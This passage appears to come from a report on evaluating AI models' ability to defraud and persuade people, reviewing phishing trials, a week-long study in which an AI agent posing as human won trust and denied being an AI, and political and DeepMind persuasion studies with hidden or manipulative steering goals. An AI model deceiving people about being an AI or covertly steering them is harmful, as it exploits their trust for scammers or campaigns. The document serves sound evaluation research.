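Longer contact may hurt a phone scam but help a romance-baiting scam. Figueiredo and colleagues found that longer calls were slightly less likely to succeed, perhaps because people had more time to notice something wrong, or because people who were already suspicious asked more questions and so made the calls longer. A romance-baiting scammer wants the contact to continue, because the target's attachment will later make a request for money persuasive. An assessor can't learn from a ten-minute call whether a model could keep up such a relationship for two months without contradicting itself.

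### Clicks and losses

Most of the experiments on people concern phishing, in which a fraudster sends messages that seem to come from someone trustworthy to get the recipient to open a link or reveal a password. Spear phishing is phishing tailored to a particular person. Researchers have measured its success in several ways, some of which fall far short of showing that the target lost anything.

*Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) showed one group of people emails written by a model and another group real phishing emails, and asked how suspicious they seemed. For ethical reasons, the researchers chose not to measure success against the people the model had targeted. In a pilot for *Assessing AI-Generated vs. Human-Authored Spear Phishing SMS Attacks* (2024), 25 people ranked text messages that GPT-4 and human writers had tailored to them and said which ones they would have clicked. People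 probably read messages more carefully when judging them for researchers than they would in daily life, so stated intentions are weak evidence of what they would do.

A click is better evidence because it is an action. Heiding and Lermen (2025), in *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, recruited 108 older volunteers through a seniors' community and a seniors' computer club in California. The volunteers agreed to take part in a study of email behaviour, and each received one to three AI-written phishing emails. Twelve of them (11%) clicked on a link. The 95% confidence interval, a rough guide to how far chance could have moved the result, runs from about 6% to 18%.

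The trial had no emails written by people, so it can't show uplift. If human-written emails would also have deceived 11%, the models added nothing to the success rate. Heiding and Lermen plausibly suggest that their result may underestimate the danger, because the volunteers knew about the study and received several messages within a few days. But they also call the people who clicked "compromised", which is a strong word, since the link only opened a page explaining the experiment.

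For fraud that ends in a payment, a click is only one step:

chance of a loss = chance of a click × chance of paying after a click × chance that the payment goes through

A loss rate can be far lower than a click rate. If 11% of people click, one in 10 of those pays, and banks stop half the payments, then 0.55% of people, or about one in 180, lose money. The rates for paying and for banks stopping payments are invented for illustration. One of the people who clicked in the trial, an 85-year-old retired physician, told the researchers that he had recently almost lost money in a real phishing scam, but his bank had declined the transfer.

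Clicks matter more if the attacker wants access. A link can open a fake login page or install harmful software, and one employee who types in a password may give the attacker a way into the whole company. An assessor testing executive impersonation could reasonably measure whether people enter a password, using an invented password or a page that does not store what they type. For romance-baiting, a click is weak evidence of success, because the scammer needs the victim to send large sums repeatedly.

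### Choosing the comparison

Without a comparison group, nobody can tell how much of a success rate is due to the model. The choice of group also determines which question the experiment can answer. Comparing the model with ordinary spam shows whether a tailored message works better than a crude one. Comparing it with skilled fraudsters shows whether it could replace or improve on the best people, and comparing it with novices shows whether it could make an unskilled criminal dangerous.

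In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) used two of these comparisons. They recruited 101 people, mostly through university flyers and email lists, and told them to expect targeted marketing emails. They randomly assigned each person to one of four groups of about 25.

| Email | How closely it fitted the recipient | People who clicked |
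| --- | --- | --- |
| Existing spam, edited until email programs accepted it | Loosely: it mentioned a research seminar | 12% |
| One email by human experts, sent to the whole group | Moderately: it offered research work to students in any field | 54% |
| Emails by an AI system for each person | Closely: the system searched the web for the person's work and interests | 54% |
| The same AI system, with a person checking and correcting | Closely | 56% |

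The click rate for the AI emails was 42 percentage points higher than for ordinary spam, which is a large average effect. But a skilled attacker would not otherwise be sending ordinary spam, and the AI emails had the same click rate as those written by human experts.

The measured difference of zero between the AI and the experts is imprecise. With about 25 people in each group, the 95% interval around 54% runs from roughly 35% to 72%, so the AI could be more than 25 points better or worse. The researchers chose a sample large enough to detect big differences, such as the one between spam and a tailored email, but it was too small to establish that two good emails are equally effective.

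The clearer advantage of the AI system was cost. When the researchers gathered information and wrote emails by hand for four targets, they took about 34 minutes per target. At $20 an hour, the labour alone would cost about $11 per target, nearly 300 times the AI system's cost of about four cents. An attacker using the AI system could therefore break even at a far lower success rate. Having a person check each email took at least a minute and raised the click rate by two percentage points, less than one person in a group of 25.

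That cost comparison overstates the AI's advantage, though, because the human experts in the trial wrote one email for the whole group, and it did as well as the emails tailored to each person. Students and researchers have enough in common for an offer of research work to appeal to most of them. Heiding and colleagues point out that the AI system would save much more if the targets had little in common.

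The recruitment also helped the attackers. Participants were expecting emails from strangers, and they had told the researchers where they studied or worked and in what field. The AI system started from those answers. However, only 60 of the 101 showed any activity after signing up, so some may never have seen their email, which would lower the click rate. Dividing the clicks by those 60 would be the wrong correction, because the researchers counted everyone who clicked as active, and the calculation would leave out people who read the email and ignored it.

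The gap between the 54% in this trial and the 11% among older people does not show that older people are harder to deceive, because the two groups received different kinds of email. The older volunteers received emails based on general templates, while the students received offers that matched their studies. The closest equivalent in the student trial is probably the ordinary spam, which 12% of students clicked.

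Neither phishing trial included a comparison with novices. This matters a great deal for fraud run from scam compounds, because a trafficked worker who has just learned a script has little in common with a phishing expert. An assessor also needs to decide whether the people in the comparison should have access to AI. All the compound insiders whom Gressel and colleagues asked about this said workers already used ChatGPT every day. A fully automated scammer should therefore be compared with a person using a chatbot. An experiment that compares a model with an unaided person will tend to overstate what full automation adds.

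### The seven-day experiment

Gressel and colleagues' experiment is closer to a romance-baiting scam than the phishing trials are, because the target has a week-long relationship with the deceiver. After a pilot with four other people, they enrolled 32 participants from a university community and its networks. Ten withdrew, leaving 22 people from 12 countries, aged from 18 to over 65.

Each participant chatted by text on WhatsApp with two partners for seven days, for at least 15 minutes a day with each. The researchers told participants that both partners were people, but one was an AI agent. Both partners followed a plan based on scammers' playbooks and posed as someone of the opposite sex, though the researchers kept the conversations platonic. On the last day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app, which stood in for a scammer's fake investment platform. Participants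 then rated how much they trusted each partner before learning that one was an AI.

They trusted the AI more. The p-value for the overall trust score was 0.007, meaning that if people trusted the two partners equally, a difference at least this large would occur by chance about seven times in 1,000. The AI's largest advantage was in emotional trust, such as feeling able to confide in the partner (p = 0.004). It also scored higher for a sense of connection (p = 0.020). Its lead in reliability, such as expecting the partner to keep a promise, could more easily be due to chance (p = 0.076).

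This pattern fits what participants wrote. They sent between 70% and 80% of their messages to the AI. One called its company "almost addictive", and several praised it as attentive or a good listener. The extra contact could explain some of the trust, since people tend to feel closer to someone they talk to more. That hardly weakens the finding for an assessor, because a model's ability to keep someone talking would help make it useful to a scammer.

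The compliance result is less secure because it comes from only 22 participants, of whom 10 (46%) installed the AI's app and 4 (18%) installed the human partners' app. The 95% intervals overlap, running from about 27% to 65% for the AI and from 7% to 39% for the human partners. But comparing them isn't quite the right test, because each participant met both partners.

A better test uses only the people who complied with one partner and refused the other. Gressel and colleagues don't report how many did, but the totals limit the possibilities. If all four people who installed the human partner's app also installed the AI's, six people complied only with the AI and none only with the human. Assuming the partners were equally persuasive, the chance of a split that one-sided, in either direction, would be 2 × (1/2)⁶, or about 0.03. If nobody installed both apps, 10 people complied only with the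 AI and four only with the human, and the p-value is about 0.18.

Researchers usually call a result statistically significant if the p-value is below 0.05. Between zero and four people could have installed both apps, and the p-value is below 0.05 only if four did. The difference may well be real, but the published totals aren't enough to show whether it is. If the true rates are 46% and 18%, an experiment in which each person met only one partner would need about 42 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

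The withdrawals add to the doubt. Gressel and colleagues attribute them to lack of time or interest, not to harm. If all 10 people who withdrew would have refused both requests, compliance would have been 31% for the AI and 13% for the human partners. Both rates would be noticeably lower, though the AI's would still be higher.

A larger sample would not fix some of the other problems. The human partners recommended a puzzle app and the AI recommended a productivity app, each with a different story. Some participants may have wanted a productivity app more than a puzzle app. Swapping the apps for half the participants would have separated the app's appeal from the partner's influence.

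The human partners also had only six hours of training. They came from the first author's university and took part as one of their ordinary work duties. Gressel and colleagues accept that professional scammers have months of practice and would probably do better. If so, a syndicate's uplift would be smaller than the gap between 46% and 18%. The partners are more comparable to a new worker in a scam compound, though such a worker would have supervisors, scripts and ChatGPT.

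The participants' instructions also said that partners would introduce themselves as part of the study team. The request to install an app therefore came from someone connected with a university experiment that had already passed an ethics review. Participants had good reason to think the app was safe, and it was. This applies to both partners, so it doesn't explain the gap between their rates, but it probably raised both above what a stranger on a dating site would achieve.

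It is also unclear whether participants believed both partners were human. After learning that one was an AI, 20 of the 22 correctly identified which. Gressel and colleagues think this was mostly hindsight, with people reinterpreting odd moments they had explained away at the time. One participant had asked the AI directly whether it was using AI to answer, and accepted its denial. Hindsight is a reasonable explanation, but it is also plausible that some participants had suspected an AI all along and were too polite to say so. Briefly asking participants before the reveal whether they had noticed anything unusual would have helped distinguish these explanations.

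It would not be reassuring if some participants were suspicious and still trusted the AI, because people can stay attached after they stop believing, as Jean Booth did. A test should therefore record trust, suspicion and compliance separately.

The experiment gives fairly good evidence that, over a week, a model from early 2025 could win the trust of educated volunteers better than briefly trained people could. It gives weaker evidence that this trust made the volunteers more likely to do what the model asked, and no evidence about how many would have invested money.

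### The people a scammer would choose

Gressel and colleagues argue that their sample understates the danger, because people from a university are probably more used to digital technology than the people scammers look for. That may be true, but the design also made the AI's task easier by requiring participants to talk to it every day, whereas most people who get a message from a stranger never reply. In that respect the participants resemble targets who have kept talking after a scammer's first messages, although they had not been selected, as those targets are, for seeming lonely, trusting and well off.

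An average can hide a small group of people who are very easy to deceive. Suppose 2% of people are vulnerable to a particular scam. An AI scammer gets money from 50% of them and a human scammer from 10%, and neither gets anything from anyone else. Across the whole population, the AI succeeds with 1% of people and the human with 0.2%, which might look like a trivial difference.

In an invented example where 2% of people are vulnerable, a study with 22 participants has a 64% chance of including none of them. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between rates of 1% and 0.2%, researchers would need nearly 1,500 people in each group. If they could recruit only vulnerable people, they would need about 20 in each, which is a reason to test the people a scammer would choose.

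These are also the people an ethics board most wants to protect. Gressel and colleagues screened out volunteers who showed signs of severe distress, checked the chats for warning signs twice a day and had a procedure for stopping a conversation. They reported no harm to anyone. Such precautions are right, but they may exclude the people whose responses would be most informative. An experiment that deliberately makes a lonely person attached to someone who does not exist can also hurt them even if they lose no money.

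Researchers could partly address this problem by recruiting people with some of the traits that scammers look for, such as living alone, having savings and often talking to strangers online, while still excluding anyone in distress, and reporting that group's results separately. Gressel and colleagues asked participants about their relationship status and how often they talked to people they had never met, but 22 participants are too few to divide into subgroups.

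Researchers could also raise the stakes without touching anyone's savings. Giving up a bonus, as participants could in Google DeepMind's experiments, is closer to a financial loss than installing an app is. But a person who risks a small bonus may still refuse to empty a retirement account, and there is no acceptable way to test that in an experiment. The evidence has to come from real crimes, where victims often can't tell investigators whether they were talking to a person or a model.

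## Measuring whether a model can shift the beliefs of a population

Researchers can test political persuasion much more directly than fraud, because it is ethical to let a model argue with thousands of volunteers about immigration or tax. The hard part is estimating how much of the measured effect would remain in a real election campaign, which is very different from a conversation in a paid survey.

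### The standard experiment

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran three experiments of the standard kind with 76,977 adults in the UK. The steps are as follows:

1. Each participant rates their agreement with a political opinion from 0 to 100.
2. A computer randomly assigns them either to a conversation with a model that argues for the opinion or to a control group that has no persuasive conversation.
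3. Everyone rates the opinion again.
4. The researchers subtract the control group's mean from the treated group's mean to get the average effect.
5. Some weeks later, they ask participants for their view again to see how much of the effect remains.

Suppose the treated group's mean rises from 50 to 62 and the control group's rises from 50 to 52. The average effect is 10 points, because about two points of the treated group's rise would have happened without the argument, judging by the control group. Everyone might have moved by 10 points, or one person in five by 50, so a 10-point effect doesn't mean that 10% of people changed sides.

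The first rating makes the experiment more precise. If ratings on an issue have a standard deviation of 25 points, researchers who collected only the second rating would need about 2,450 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a two-point effect. If the two ratings have a correlation of 0.8, adjusting for the first reduces that to about 880 per group.

A cheaper method is to ask people how persuasive a message seems. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) criticise OpenAI for relying mainly on this method to rate the political persuasion risk of its o1 model. They cite earlier research in which the messages people rated as persuasive were rarely the ones that changed minds.

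### What makes a model more persuasive

Hackenburg and colleagues tested 19 models on 707 political issues. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average, although participants could leave after two turns and still be paid. The researchers varied the model, its training and its instructions separately, so they could estimate how much each added to the average effect.

| Change | Points added to the average effect |
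| --- | --- |
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 |
| A newer version of GPT-4o, thought to be the same size but with different post-training | 3.5 |
| A reward model that picks each reply, added to open models | 2.3 |
| The same method added to commercial models | 0.6 |
| An instruction to use facts and evidence, compared with a basic instruction to be persuasive | 2.3 |
| Information about the participant | 0.4 |
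| A conversation instead of a 200-word message | 2.9 to 3.6 |

Post-training is the training a model receives after it has learned from a large body of text, and it shapes how the model responds. The reward model is a second model that the researchers trained on earlier conversations to predict which reply would change a person's mind most. It chose from at least 12 candidate replies at each turn.

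The figure for computing power is the least certain one for the newest models. Among models that their developers had post-trained, the estimated gain was only 0.3 points (95% interval −1.2 to 1.9), so an assessor can't use a new model's size to infer how persuasive it is. The reward model also raised the effect of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that anyone can download, from about 6 points to about 9, matching the much larger GPT-4o from August 2024. A campaign using a downloaded model doesn't have to get past a commercial developer's safeguards.

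An evaluator who gives a model a basic instruction and no extra training will probably underestimate what a determined campaign could do with it. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would shift opinions by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.5 points among people who initially disagreed. The average combination they tested shifted opinions by 9.4 points.

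Personalisation added less than many people had feared. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, also found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. They found no clear advantage for interactive messages either, whereas Hackenburg and colleagues found a large one. That advantage appeared with two different models, so the evidence for it is strong in the kind of conversation they tested, but it may not apply to every kind of interaction.

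Instructing the model to use facts made it more persuasive than instructing it to tell stories or appeal to the participant's moral values. Across the eight strategies tested, each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with an increase in persuasion of about 0.3 points. This is a correlation, and strategies that produce more claims may also differ in other ways.

When models made more claims, they also made more errors. Overall, the researchers' automated fact-checker rated 81% of claims as accurate. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts and evidence, its accuracy was 62%, compared with 78% under other instructions. But the errors don't seem to be what persuaded people. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make information up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. False claims look more like a by-product of making so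 many claims, so a campaign could spread a lot of misinformation without intending to.

### Candidates and votes

Opinions on policy are often easier to change than support for a presidential candidate. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) describes experiments in which Rand's team compared voters in the US, Canada and Poland. In the US experiment, each participant exchanged three rounds of messages with a model that argued for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. According to AEI's *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion*, the pro-Harris model moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her. Vargiu and Nai report effects of more than 10 points on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs.

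Much of the gap probably comes from how firmly people already held their views. Most Americans knew what they thought of Trump, while many Massachusetts voters may have given little thought to psychedelics. An assessor should therefore not treat an average effect as a fixed property of the model, because the same model could look weak in a test about a famous politician and powerful in one about an obscure policy.

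The size of the measured effect also depends on which groups are compared. The report that roughly one in 10 Canadians and Poles switched their stated vote probably comes from comparing people who talked to rival models. In Canada, people who talked to the model supporting Mark Carney were 8.4 percentage points more likely to say they would vote for him than people who talked to the model supporting Pierre Poilievre. The corresponding gap for Poilievre was 9.8 points. Each gap combines the votes one model won for a candidate with the votes the rival model took from him.

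A campaign deciding whether to use a chatbot would want to know how many votes it would add. Lin and colleagues came closer to measuring this when they also compared people's answers before and after the conversation. The pro-Carney model raised his stated vote by 5.0 percentage points, and the pro-Poilievre model raised his by 7.2. In the US, the equivalent gains were 2.1 points for Harris and 1.4 for Trump. This comparison had no untreated control group, but few people would have changed their minds for other reasons during a short chat.

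The models also made a candidate's existing supporters in the US more likely to say they would vote. On a 100-point scale of voting likelihood, the gain was 2.6 points among Trump supporters who talked to the pro-Trump model and 2.4 among Harris supporters who talked to the pro-Harris one. The median Trump supporter had already answered 100, which left little room for an increase. A test that measures only which candidate people prefer would miss any votes gained this way.

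All these results measure stated intentions, which people may not carry out. An assessor also shouldn't convert changes in attitude directly into votes. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) cites experiments in which campaign adverts raised a candidate's favourability by 0.049 points on a five-point scale but moved vote choice by 0.7 percentage points, an effect too small to distinguish from zero.

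### Comparisons with human persuaders

To estimate how much a model would help a campaign, researchers compare models with human persuaders. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined earlier comparisons and found an overall difference of only 0.02 standard deviations. But the results varied widely with the model, the topic and whether people had a conversation or read a single message, so the average is weak evidence of how persuasive the best current model would be in a live conversation.

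*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) tested persuasion with a quiz of 10 two-choice questions that paid participants for correct answers. Some participants worked alone. Others chatted with a partner who argued for the right answer on some questions and the wrong one on others. The partner was either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person who earned money when the quiz taker chose the assigned answer, and so had a financial reason to try hard.

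Quiz takers chose the answer Claude argued for 67.5% of the time, compared with 59.9% for the human persuaders. These compliance rates include people who would have given the same answer anyway. The accuracy scores are easier to interpret:

| Partner | Correct answers when the partner argued for the right one | Correct answers when the partner argued for the wrong one |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.4% | 55.1% |
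| Paid human | 78.0% | 62.4% |

People working alone got 70.2% right. Compared with that baseline, Claude lowered accuracy by an average of 15.1 percentage points when it misled people, and the human persuaders lowered it by 7.8. The difference of 7.3 points is a better guide to uplift than either figure, at least for a campaign that would otherwise employ similar persuaders.

This advantage may not apply to every model or last through repeated contact. When Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment with DeepSeek v3, its overall compliance rate did not differ significantly from that of the human persuaders. Claude's lead over the human persuaders began at about 13 points and shrank by about one point with each question. Quiz takers were less likely to follow Claude's later advice if they had remained confident of the right answer while it argued for the wrong one. Voters may find it harder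 to notice that they are being misled, because few know the relevant statistics in advance.

The human persuaders were ordinary online workers, so a campaign might still do better by hiring experts. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* tested this in 2025 and 2026 with 6,923 participants, who weren't told whether their partner was a person or an AI. The control group chatted with a model about a non-political topic. The models had instructions to persuade with information, the strategy that worked best in the earlier UK experiments.

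| Human persuaders | How the researchers chose them | Human average effect | AI's lead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 132 laypeople | At random from an online panel | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| 87 selected laypeople | Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| 56 elite debaters | At least semifinalists in a major international competition | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| 19 professional canvassers | Staff with a median of about 10,000 career conversations | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |

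The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the issues and had about eight hours of paid research time. The researchers later gave 43 of them eight hours with a coaching tool that showed what the AI would have said at any point in their earlier conversations. These debaters then made more claims per conversation and became one point more persuasive, though that gain could easily have been due to chance.

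Speed explains much of the AI's lead. The models averaged 294 words per reply and began almost immediately, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When the researchers made the models reply at human speed and length, the models' checkable claims fell from about 37 to about 12 per conversation, and they did no better than the coached debaters.

The experiment may overstate the lead a campaign would see, because the researchers turned off copying and pasting, while real campaign staff could paste in prepared answers. A campaign's best alternative might also be an advert rather than a conversation.

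The speed result also matters for covert influence operations. A bot posing as a neighbour would look suspicious if it sent 300 words in a second, so it would probably have to slow down and lose most of its advantage over a skilled person, though it would still be cheaper. Pretending to be human may not make its arguments more convincing. In one of Chen and colleagues' experiments, a chatbot that called itself human and one that called itself an AI were equally persuasive. An operation might still need its bots to pose as humans to get people to talk to them, particularly if it works for a foreign government.

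### From attitudes to actions

The 2026 experiments also tested whether the AI could persuade people to give away real money. The researchers hired 18 canvassers from a British fundraising firm that had raised money for Save the Children, and compared them with Claude Opus 4.6. After the conversation, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to the charity. Compared with the control group, the AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence and the canvassers by about 7 pence.

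Most of the AI's advantage came from larger gifts rather than more donors. The share of people who gave anything was only six percentage points higher with the AI than with the canvassers. Donations are better evidence than stated intentions because participants gave up money they could have kept. But the most anyone could give was £1, and donating to a well-known charity is easier than changing one's vote.

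The strategy that changes attitudes most may be poor at getting people to act. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* cites an earlier experiment, *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), which found that effects on attitudes and behaviour could be uncorrelated, and that conversations full of information were less effective at getting people to take political action. An assessor concerned about turnout, protests or petitions should measure those actions directly.

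### How long the effect lasts

To test how long persuasion lasts, Chen and colleagues used an argument for letting undocumented immigrants pay the lower tuition that public colleges charge state residents. They asked participants about their views immediately afterward and again five weeks later.

| Experiment | Time until follow-up | Share of the AI's effect that remained |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | One month | 36% to 42% |
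| Lin and colleagues | One month | About a third |
| Chen and colleagues | Five weeks | 57% |
| *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* | 5 to 10 months | 14% |

The share of the chatbot's effect that lasted in Chen and colleagues' study depends on the measure. On their average agreement scale, the effect fell from 0.36 points to 0.21, so about 58% remained. The increase in the share of people who supported lower tuition shrank from about 13 percentage points to about 5, so only around 38% remained.

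In the longest follow-up, the AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect fell from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. The extra donations had also disappeared about four and a half months later, when the researchers offered people a new £1 bonus.

Even the small effect on attitudes that remains months after the conversation is informative, because by then participants are less likely to be giving the answer they think researchers want. A campaign can avoid most of the decay by contacting people shortly before they vote, so an assessor should choose the follow-up time to match the threat.

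### From a conversation to a population

The average effect in these experiments applies only to people who had the conversation. To estimate the effect on the whole population, an assessor multiplies that average by the share of people who take part and the share of the effect that lasts, as in the formula for votes gained.

In an invented example, a conversation shifts attitudes by 10 points, 5% of the population is willing to have it, and 40% of the effect remains on election day. The population effect is:

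10 × 0.05 × 0.40 = 0.2 points

A headline result of 10 points has become an average shift of a fifth of a point on the attitude scale.

The share of people willing to take part may be the most important figure. In the experiments, researchers paid people for their attention. Chen and colleagues tried to recruit participants from outside a survey panel through adverts on Meta's platforms, which offered $1 for a conversation with a chatbot. Of the 8,253 people who saw the advert, only 73 (0.9%) wrote at least two messages. Using 0.9% instead of 5% in the example reduces the population effect to less than 0.04 points.

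The calculation also assumes that people who volunteer for the conversation respond like those in the experiment. Volunteers might be more open to persuasion, or they might already agree and only want to talk about politics. Chen and colleagues read the transcripts and found that people from the paid survey panel engaged more with the chatbot than people recruited through Meta adverts. The average effect in the panel may therefore overstate the effect on the wider public.

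A campaign wouldn't have this problem if people were already talking to the model. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* notes that hundreds of millions of people use general chatbots each week, sometimes to discuss politics. If half the population discussed an election with a chatbot that favoured one side, the shift in the invented example would be two points instead of 0.2. But someone would probably have to instruct the chatbot to take that side. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* found a large persuasive effect when researchers told a model to argue a position and no detectable effect when it only provided information. A company that controls a popular chatbot could therefore be a more serious threat than a campaign that has to find each participant through an advert.

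Opposing messages reduce the effect further. Participants in Lin and colleagues' US experiment each talked to a model supporting one candidate, while real voters hear from both sides. If two campaigns reach the same voters with equally persuasive chatbots, much of the effect on candidate preference may cancel out. An experiment could test this by having some participants talk to both models in random order. The campaigns' efforts to get their own supporters to vote could still raise turnout on both sides.

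### The cost of persuading a voter

Chen and colleagues estimated that persuading one voter costs $48 to $74 with a chatbot and $100 with a video advert. The range for chatbots reflects different ways of finding people to talk to. A conversation cost $2.39 through the survey panel Prolific and $3.68 through a Meta advert without a payment to participants. The researchers assumed that each conversation raised support by five percentage points in the long run, so one additional supporter required 20 conversations:

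$2.39 ÷ 0.05 = about $48

$3.68 ÷ 0.05 = about $74

The comparison with video adverts is much less secure. In the survey, the human video had about the same effect as the chatbot, but people pay less attention to adverts in daily life. Chen and colleagues asked 12 academics and campaign professionals how much of the effect would remain in the real world. The median answer was 14%, but they used the lowest answer, 1%, for the video and 100% for the chatbot.

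This choice determines which method looks cheaper. With the median answer of 14%, the video would cost about $7 per persuaded voter. The video becomes cheaper than even the $48 chatbot conversation if it keeps just over 2% of its survey effect. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their assumptions are uneven. Someone who chooses to chat is probably more attentive than someone waiting for an advert to end, so it is reasonable to reduce the chatbot's estimated effect by less, but it is hard to justify not reducing it at all.

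Also, a "persuaded voter" in this estimate is someone who came to support lower tuition fees for undocumented immigrants. Chen and colleagues didn't observe anyone's vote, and changing a vote for president could cost far more.

Video adverts are also easier to scale up. Prolific had around 110,000 active users in the US, so a campaign that persuaded 5% of them would gain only 5,500 supporters. Some campaigns now text voters directly, which might be a cheaper way to find participants than Meta adverts. The cost per vote would depend on how many people replied and kept talking, which the Meta experiment can't show.

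Chen and colleagues tested models from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may be more persuasive. But a campaign's total effect also depends on how many people it reaches. If a new model doubled the average effect on each person reached but the campaign reached half as many people, the total effect would be the same.

### Influence operations in the field

Experiments can show that a model is persuasive, but not whether a real influence operation reached an audience. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* cites reports that political campaigns and covert influence operations now use AI for two-way text conversations with the public. Their use of AI is evidence of intent, but not of any change in people's beliefs.

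An assessor should first check whether real people saw the messages, since fake accounts can like and share each other's posts. Replies from real people are better evidence of an audience than views, and long conversations are better still because they most resemble the conditions in the experiments. A model's developer can see what an operation asked the model to write, but the social media platform has the data on who read it.

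Comparing people who saw the messages with people who didn't would not establish whether the messages changed anyone's beliefs. Someone who follows an account that attacks a politician probably disliked that politician already, so the operation may look persuasive only because it attracted people who agreed with it.

An open campaign can avoid this problem by choosing at random which voters its chatbot texts. In the US, official records show who voted, though not for whom, so researchers could compare turnout between voters assigned to receive texts and the rest without asking people whether they voted. Text messages from human volunteers have measurably changed voters' behaviour, which suggests that such an experiment could detect any effect from AI. The experiment would have to use a representative sample of voters and count everyone the campaign tried to contact, including those who never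 replied.

For covert operations, the best available evidence will usually be much weaker. There is strong laboratory evidence that models can persuade people, but the discovery of an AI-run operation is not evidence that it shifted a population's beliefs.

### When people change their minds for good reasons

These experiments count a change in belief the same way whether rational persuasion or false claims caused it, so a high average effect is not necessarily a sign of harm. An assessor who treats the whole effect as manipulation would classify a very good explanation as dangerous.

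Researchers can't rely on participants to notice inaccurate claims. In the 2026 experiments, the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with whether participants felt the persuader had lied. Accurate and inaccurate claims were also about equally persuasive. Researchers therefore need to check the claims directly and look for important facts that the model left out.

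The quiz experiment shows the difference more clearly because every question had a correct answer. Claude raised people's accuracy by 12.2 percentage points when arguing for the right answer and lowered it by 15.1 points when arguing for the wrong one. Political questions rarely have an agreed correct answer. An assessor can check whether a model described a tax policy accurately, but not whether a voter was right to support it.

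## Testing whether the two hazards rest on the same ability

Testing a ten-minute political chat takes much less work than testing a week of feigned friendship. If one ability lay behind both hazards, and models that did well on the political test reliably did well on the friendship test, a developer could run only the political one. If the abilities are separate, a developer that runs only the political test learns nothing about fraud.

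Three findings would point to a shared ability:

- models that score high on a fraud test also score high on a political test
- training that makes a model better at one makes it better at the other
- the same tactics work in both

A more capable model writes better and follows instructions more closely, so it may do better at fraud, politics and tax law alike. Its scores on fraud and political tests could therefore rise together because of general ability. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026), which examines 56 AI benchmarks, checks whether tests of the same thing correlate with each other and whether tests of different things remain distinguishable. By the same checks, if a fraud test and a political test correlate no more closely with each other than with a science exam, the results give no evidence of a special ability to persuade.

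### Google DeepMind's nine studies

Google DeepMind's evaluation of its Gemini 3 Pro model measured how well the model influenced people on very different subjects. Akbulut and colleagues ran nine studies, one for each combination of three domains (public policy, finance and health) and three countries (the UK, the US and India), with 10,101 participants in total. In the policy studies, people gave their view of a national policy. In the finance studies, they divided an imaginary sum, such as $1,000, between a steady fund and a risky one. In the health studies, they chose between two invented supplements, one more effective and the other less likely to cause side effects.

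About a third of the participants read information cards that favoured one option. The rest chatted for at least five turns with the model, which had a hidden goal of promoting one option. The researchers told the model to use manipulative cues with half of these people (explicit steering) and not to deceive the other half (non-explicit steering).

The researchers then counted four outcomes. A belief was strengthened if someone who started neutral or on the promoted side moved at least half the remaining distance to the promoted end of the scale. It flipped if someone who started on the other side crossed the midpoint. People committed in principle by signing a petition or asking to speak to a financial or health adviser. They committed money by donating part of a bonus to a campaign group, staking an extra bonus on their chosen investments, or giving up part of a bonus for a trial of the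 supplement.

Akbulut and colleagues report the results as odds ratios. The odds of an outcome are the number of people who showed it divided by the number who didn't. In finance, 316 people strengthened their belief after talking to the explicitly steered model and 328 did not, so the odds were 0.96. With the cards, 99 did and 489 did not, so the odds were 0.20. Dividing the first figure by the second, before rounding, gives an odds ratio of 4.76. A ratio of 1 means the odds were the same with the model as with the cards. The ranges in brackets are 95% intervals.

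| Outcome | Steering | Finance | Public policy | Health |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Belief strengthened | Explicit | 4.76 (3.65–6.21) | 1.46 (1.17–1.81) | 1.04 (0.82–1.32) |
| Belief strengthened | Non-explicit | 3.53 (2.71–4.61) | 1.39 (1.12–1.73) | 0.73 (0.58–0.93) |
| Belief flipped | Explicit | 3.44 (2.63–4.51) | 2.10 (1.64–2.69) | 1.42 (1.11–1.82) |
| Belief flipped | Non-explicit | 3.05 (2.33–3.98) | 1.83 (1.43–2.35) | 0.79 (0.62–1.02) |
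| Commitment in principle | Explicit | 1.20 (0.96–1.49) | 1.34 (1.13–1.58) | 1.07 (0.87–1.32) |
| Commitment in principle | Non-explicit | 1.16 (0.93–1.45) | 1.25 (1.06–1.48) | 1.05 (0.85–1.29) |
| Money | Explicit | 1.52 (1.28–1.81) | 1.25 (0.99–1.58) | 1.16 (0.87–1.53) |
| Money | Non-explicit | 1.38 (1.16–1.63) | 1.25 (0.98–1.58) | 1.02 (0.77–1.36) |

The model affected beliefs strongly in finance, less in policy and least in health, where the version without explicit steering strengthened beliefs less often than the cards did. Health participants also rated the model as less knowledgeable and more repetitive. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that its safeguards on health topics may have made it less engaging.

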